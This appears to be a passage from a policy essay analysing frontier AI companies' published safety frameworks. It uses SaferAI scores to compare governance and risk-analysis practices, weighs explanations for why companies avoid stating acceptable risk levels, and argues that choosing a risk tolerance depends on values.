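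| Area | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% | 22 |

Good governance practices exist, but most AI companies haven't written them into their frameworks. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors, yet the median AI company scores zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve score zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues call this an adoption problem. In risk analysis, which includes setting a risk tolerance and thresholds, even the companies' best practices combined score only 39 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest this could be an innovation problem, meaning that nobody has yet developed good practices for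 companies to adopt.

The scores for safeguards support this reading. The best score is 74 per cent for protecting a model from theft and 40 per cent for preventing its misuse. Companies can use ordinary cybersecurity to protect against theft, but they have had to invent much of the protection against misuse. Amazon, which scored 74 per cent, named specific encryption standards that it already uses in its cloud business.

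A peer ceiling measures what at least one company was willing to write down, which weakens the argument. A high ceiling shows that a commitment is possible, but a low one could mean that every company has the same reason to avoid it, however good the science is. For example, all twelve companies score zero for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, though no scientific obstacle prevents them from making that promise.

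Incentives probably differ between the two areas. A company can appoint a risk officer at modest cost, and doing so may make it look more responsible. Publishing an acceptable probability of catastrophe would be awkward for any company. If it announced that it would accept a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, journalists would quote the figure at once, and victims' lawyers would quote it after an attack. Both would find a phrase like "low risk" much harder to use against the company.

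SaferAI's own weights allow a rough estimate of how much of the low ceiling has nothing to do with missing science. About 7 per cent of the risk-analysis score depends on consulting outsiders about the risk tolerance and justifying it, and companies score almost nothing on either. Another 13 per cent depends on a clear policy of halting development when safeguards fall short, for which the best score is 50 per cent. Full marks on these criteria would raise the ceiling from 39 to about 52 per cent:

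$$39+(7\times 0.95)+(13\times 0.5)\approx 52$$

That would close more than a third of the gap between the ceilings for risk analysis and governance. Much of the rest depends on numerical thresholds and on evidence that safeguards keep risk below the tolerance. Companies can much more plausibly blame missing methods for failing to provide these.

Part of the governance ceiling comes from G42's framework, which SaferAI helped to write. On management risk committees, for example, the next best company scored only 25 per cent. Such committees are still feasible, but without G42 the contrast between the two areas would be smaller.

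### What companies could do without new science

Companies rarely justified their limits or consulted outsiders about them. Loose wording in the pledge can't explain this, because the pledge included both steps. A lack of methods for estimating risk can't explain it either, because a company that doesn't know the probability of an attack can still write that it thinks a higher limit would put the public at too much risk, and list the people it consulted.

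The Forum wrote in February 2025 that setting risk thresholds should follow a discussion among everyone involved in developing and using AI. In June it called for "inclusive public discourse" about which risks are worth accepting. Yet its members' frameworks contain almost no sign of such a discussion.

Companies also already know how to start looking for unfamiliar dangers. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, included a dedicated programme to identify new categories of risk, and researchers have published methods for open-ended red-teaming. Yet in SaferAI's later assessment, no company scored above 10 per cent for having such a process. Since OpenAI had already written a commitment of this kind, a lack of ideas is a poor explanation for the low scores.

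Legal caution may explain some of the silence. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but reply that frameworks are supposed to provide this accountability. Experts at a workshop organised by Jackson and colleagues worried that a developer may have strong reasons not to disclose a danger before it has a fix, because disclosure could lead to lawsuits or damage its reputation. They suggested "safe harbour" rules to protect companies that disclose such risks in good faith.

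The fines in California's SB 53 can't be the original cause of the vagueness, because all six Forum members had published frameworks by June 2025, three months before the governor signed the law. Companies could already have worried about ordinary lawsuits and bad publicity, but no public document shows how much those worries influenced the wording.

### Withdrawn figures and the learning defence

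Companies that published figures and later withdrew them could at least state a number, though the number may sometimes have been unusable. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely, which suggests that Google DeepMind's "2x" figure for the pace of AI research would have been hard to apply. But Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for dropping it.

A lack of testing methods is a less convincing explanation for why xAI removed its last two limits, on dangerous answers and dishonesty, because it could still test for both at the time. Legal caution would explain the removal better, though nothing proves it was the reason.

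Another defence is that companies are still learning. Stelling and colleagues say a framework can serve two purposes. It can help a company develop its own risk management, in which case flexible wording and unfinished plans may be appropriate, or it can let regulators and the public hold the company to account, which requires commitments specific enough to check. They conclude that current frameworks suit the first purpose better, but don't say which purpose is right. Supporters of flexibility argue that rigid commitments can distort a company's judgement of risk. For instance, a company that must halt after a certain finding has a reason not to look for it.

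Internal learning explains Anthropic's revisions fairly well, because the company usually publishes its reasons and other developers can learn from them. It is less convincing when companies delete text without explanation. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework listed the information the company would use to monitor released models, including misuse incidents and continued testing. Version 3.0 replaced the list with the phrase "post-market monitoring". xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards in its draft but left this out of the final version. Staff may have kept fuller plans in private, but accountability and transparency were two of the three headings in the Seoul pledge. The Frontier Model Forum also counts accountability among the benefits of thresholds, and warns that decisions may become "more ad hoc" without them.

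The table shows which explanations could account for the main pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Missing methods | Commercial and legal caution | Loose pledge | Internal learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No framework gives an acceptable probability of catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent researchers also avoid naming a figure | Partly | No | No | No |
| Protection against theft scores higher than protection against misuse | Yes | Partly | No | No |
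| Companies rarely justify a tolerance or consult outsiders about it | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Companies withdrew details without explaining why | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

The row on probability shows the most striking omission but is the least informative, because all four explanations fit it. Missing methods probably account for much of the difficulty in measuring risk and testing safeguards. They don't account for the lack of explanation and consultation, since companies could have provided both in 2025.

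### Would agreement prove that the science is mature?

The science would not improve if all twelve companies adopted the same threshold. Companies that wrote their frameworks after Seoul could copy three earlier ones, so their shared preference for capability thresholds is partly imitation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025) announced an "emerging industry consensus on a core biosafety threshold", which came out of discussions among member companies and biosafety experts. Those discussions may have produced a sensible threshold, but the agreement is weaker evidence for it than if the participants had reached the same answer separately.

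Regulators in older industries copy one another too. Many set the acceptable yearly risk of death for an individual at one in a million, and Koessler and colleagues suggest copying may be the reason. A copied limit is a convention rather than a scientific finding, but it is still useful because it lets outsiders compare companies.

Agreement is better evidence when it comes from independent methods. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models on different assumptions. If the models give similar estimates, people can be more confident in the result, and if they don't, the differences show which assumptions matter most. Weather forecasters combine models this way and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI companies' thresholds have no comparable record, since nobody has seen which of them would have prevented a catastrophe.

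Disagreement can also be useful early on. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update notes that the variety of frameworks may reveal over time which approaches work best. Someone has to compare the results for that to happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, no standard audits, and no established way to check a company's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. Without those checks, companies could keep using different thresholds for years without anyone learning which is better.

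### The choice that measurement can't make

Even perfect measurement wouldn't determine how much risk to tolerate. Suppose (with invented figures) everyone knows that a model will add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and that it will speed up medical research enough to save 50 lives a year. On average, the model would cause 0.1 deaths a year and save 50 lives, so a person who only counts lives would release it. Another person might accept the same figures but object that the potential victims never agreed to the risk, or that they aren't the patients who would benefit.

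Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs in choosing an acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on reducing the risk, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Perfect measurement would remove only the question about uncertainty. The other two depend on values such as general welfare, fairness and individual rights. American oil and gas facilities, for instance, must meet stricter risk limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons. Better accident data could improve estimates of the danger a facility poses to a school, but people would still have to decide whether children deserve more protection than others.

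A company can reasonably say that it shouldn't make this choice for everyone. But when it releases a model, it accepts whatever risk the model carries, whether or not it has stated a limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update notes that companies' risk thresholds are often implicit in decisions such as restricting access or delaying a release. A company could instead publish a provisional limit, give its reasons and invite governments and the public to object. This would require no better estimates than those it already uses to decide to release a model.
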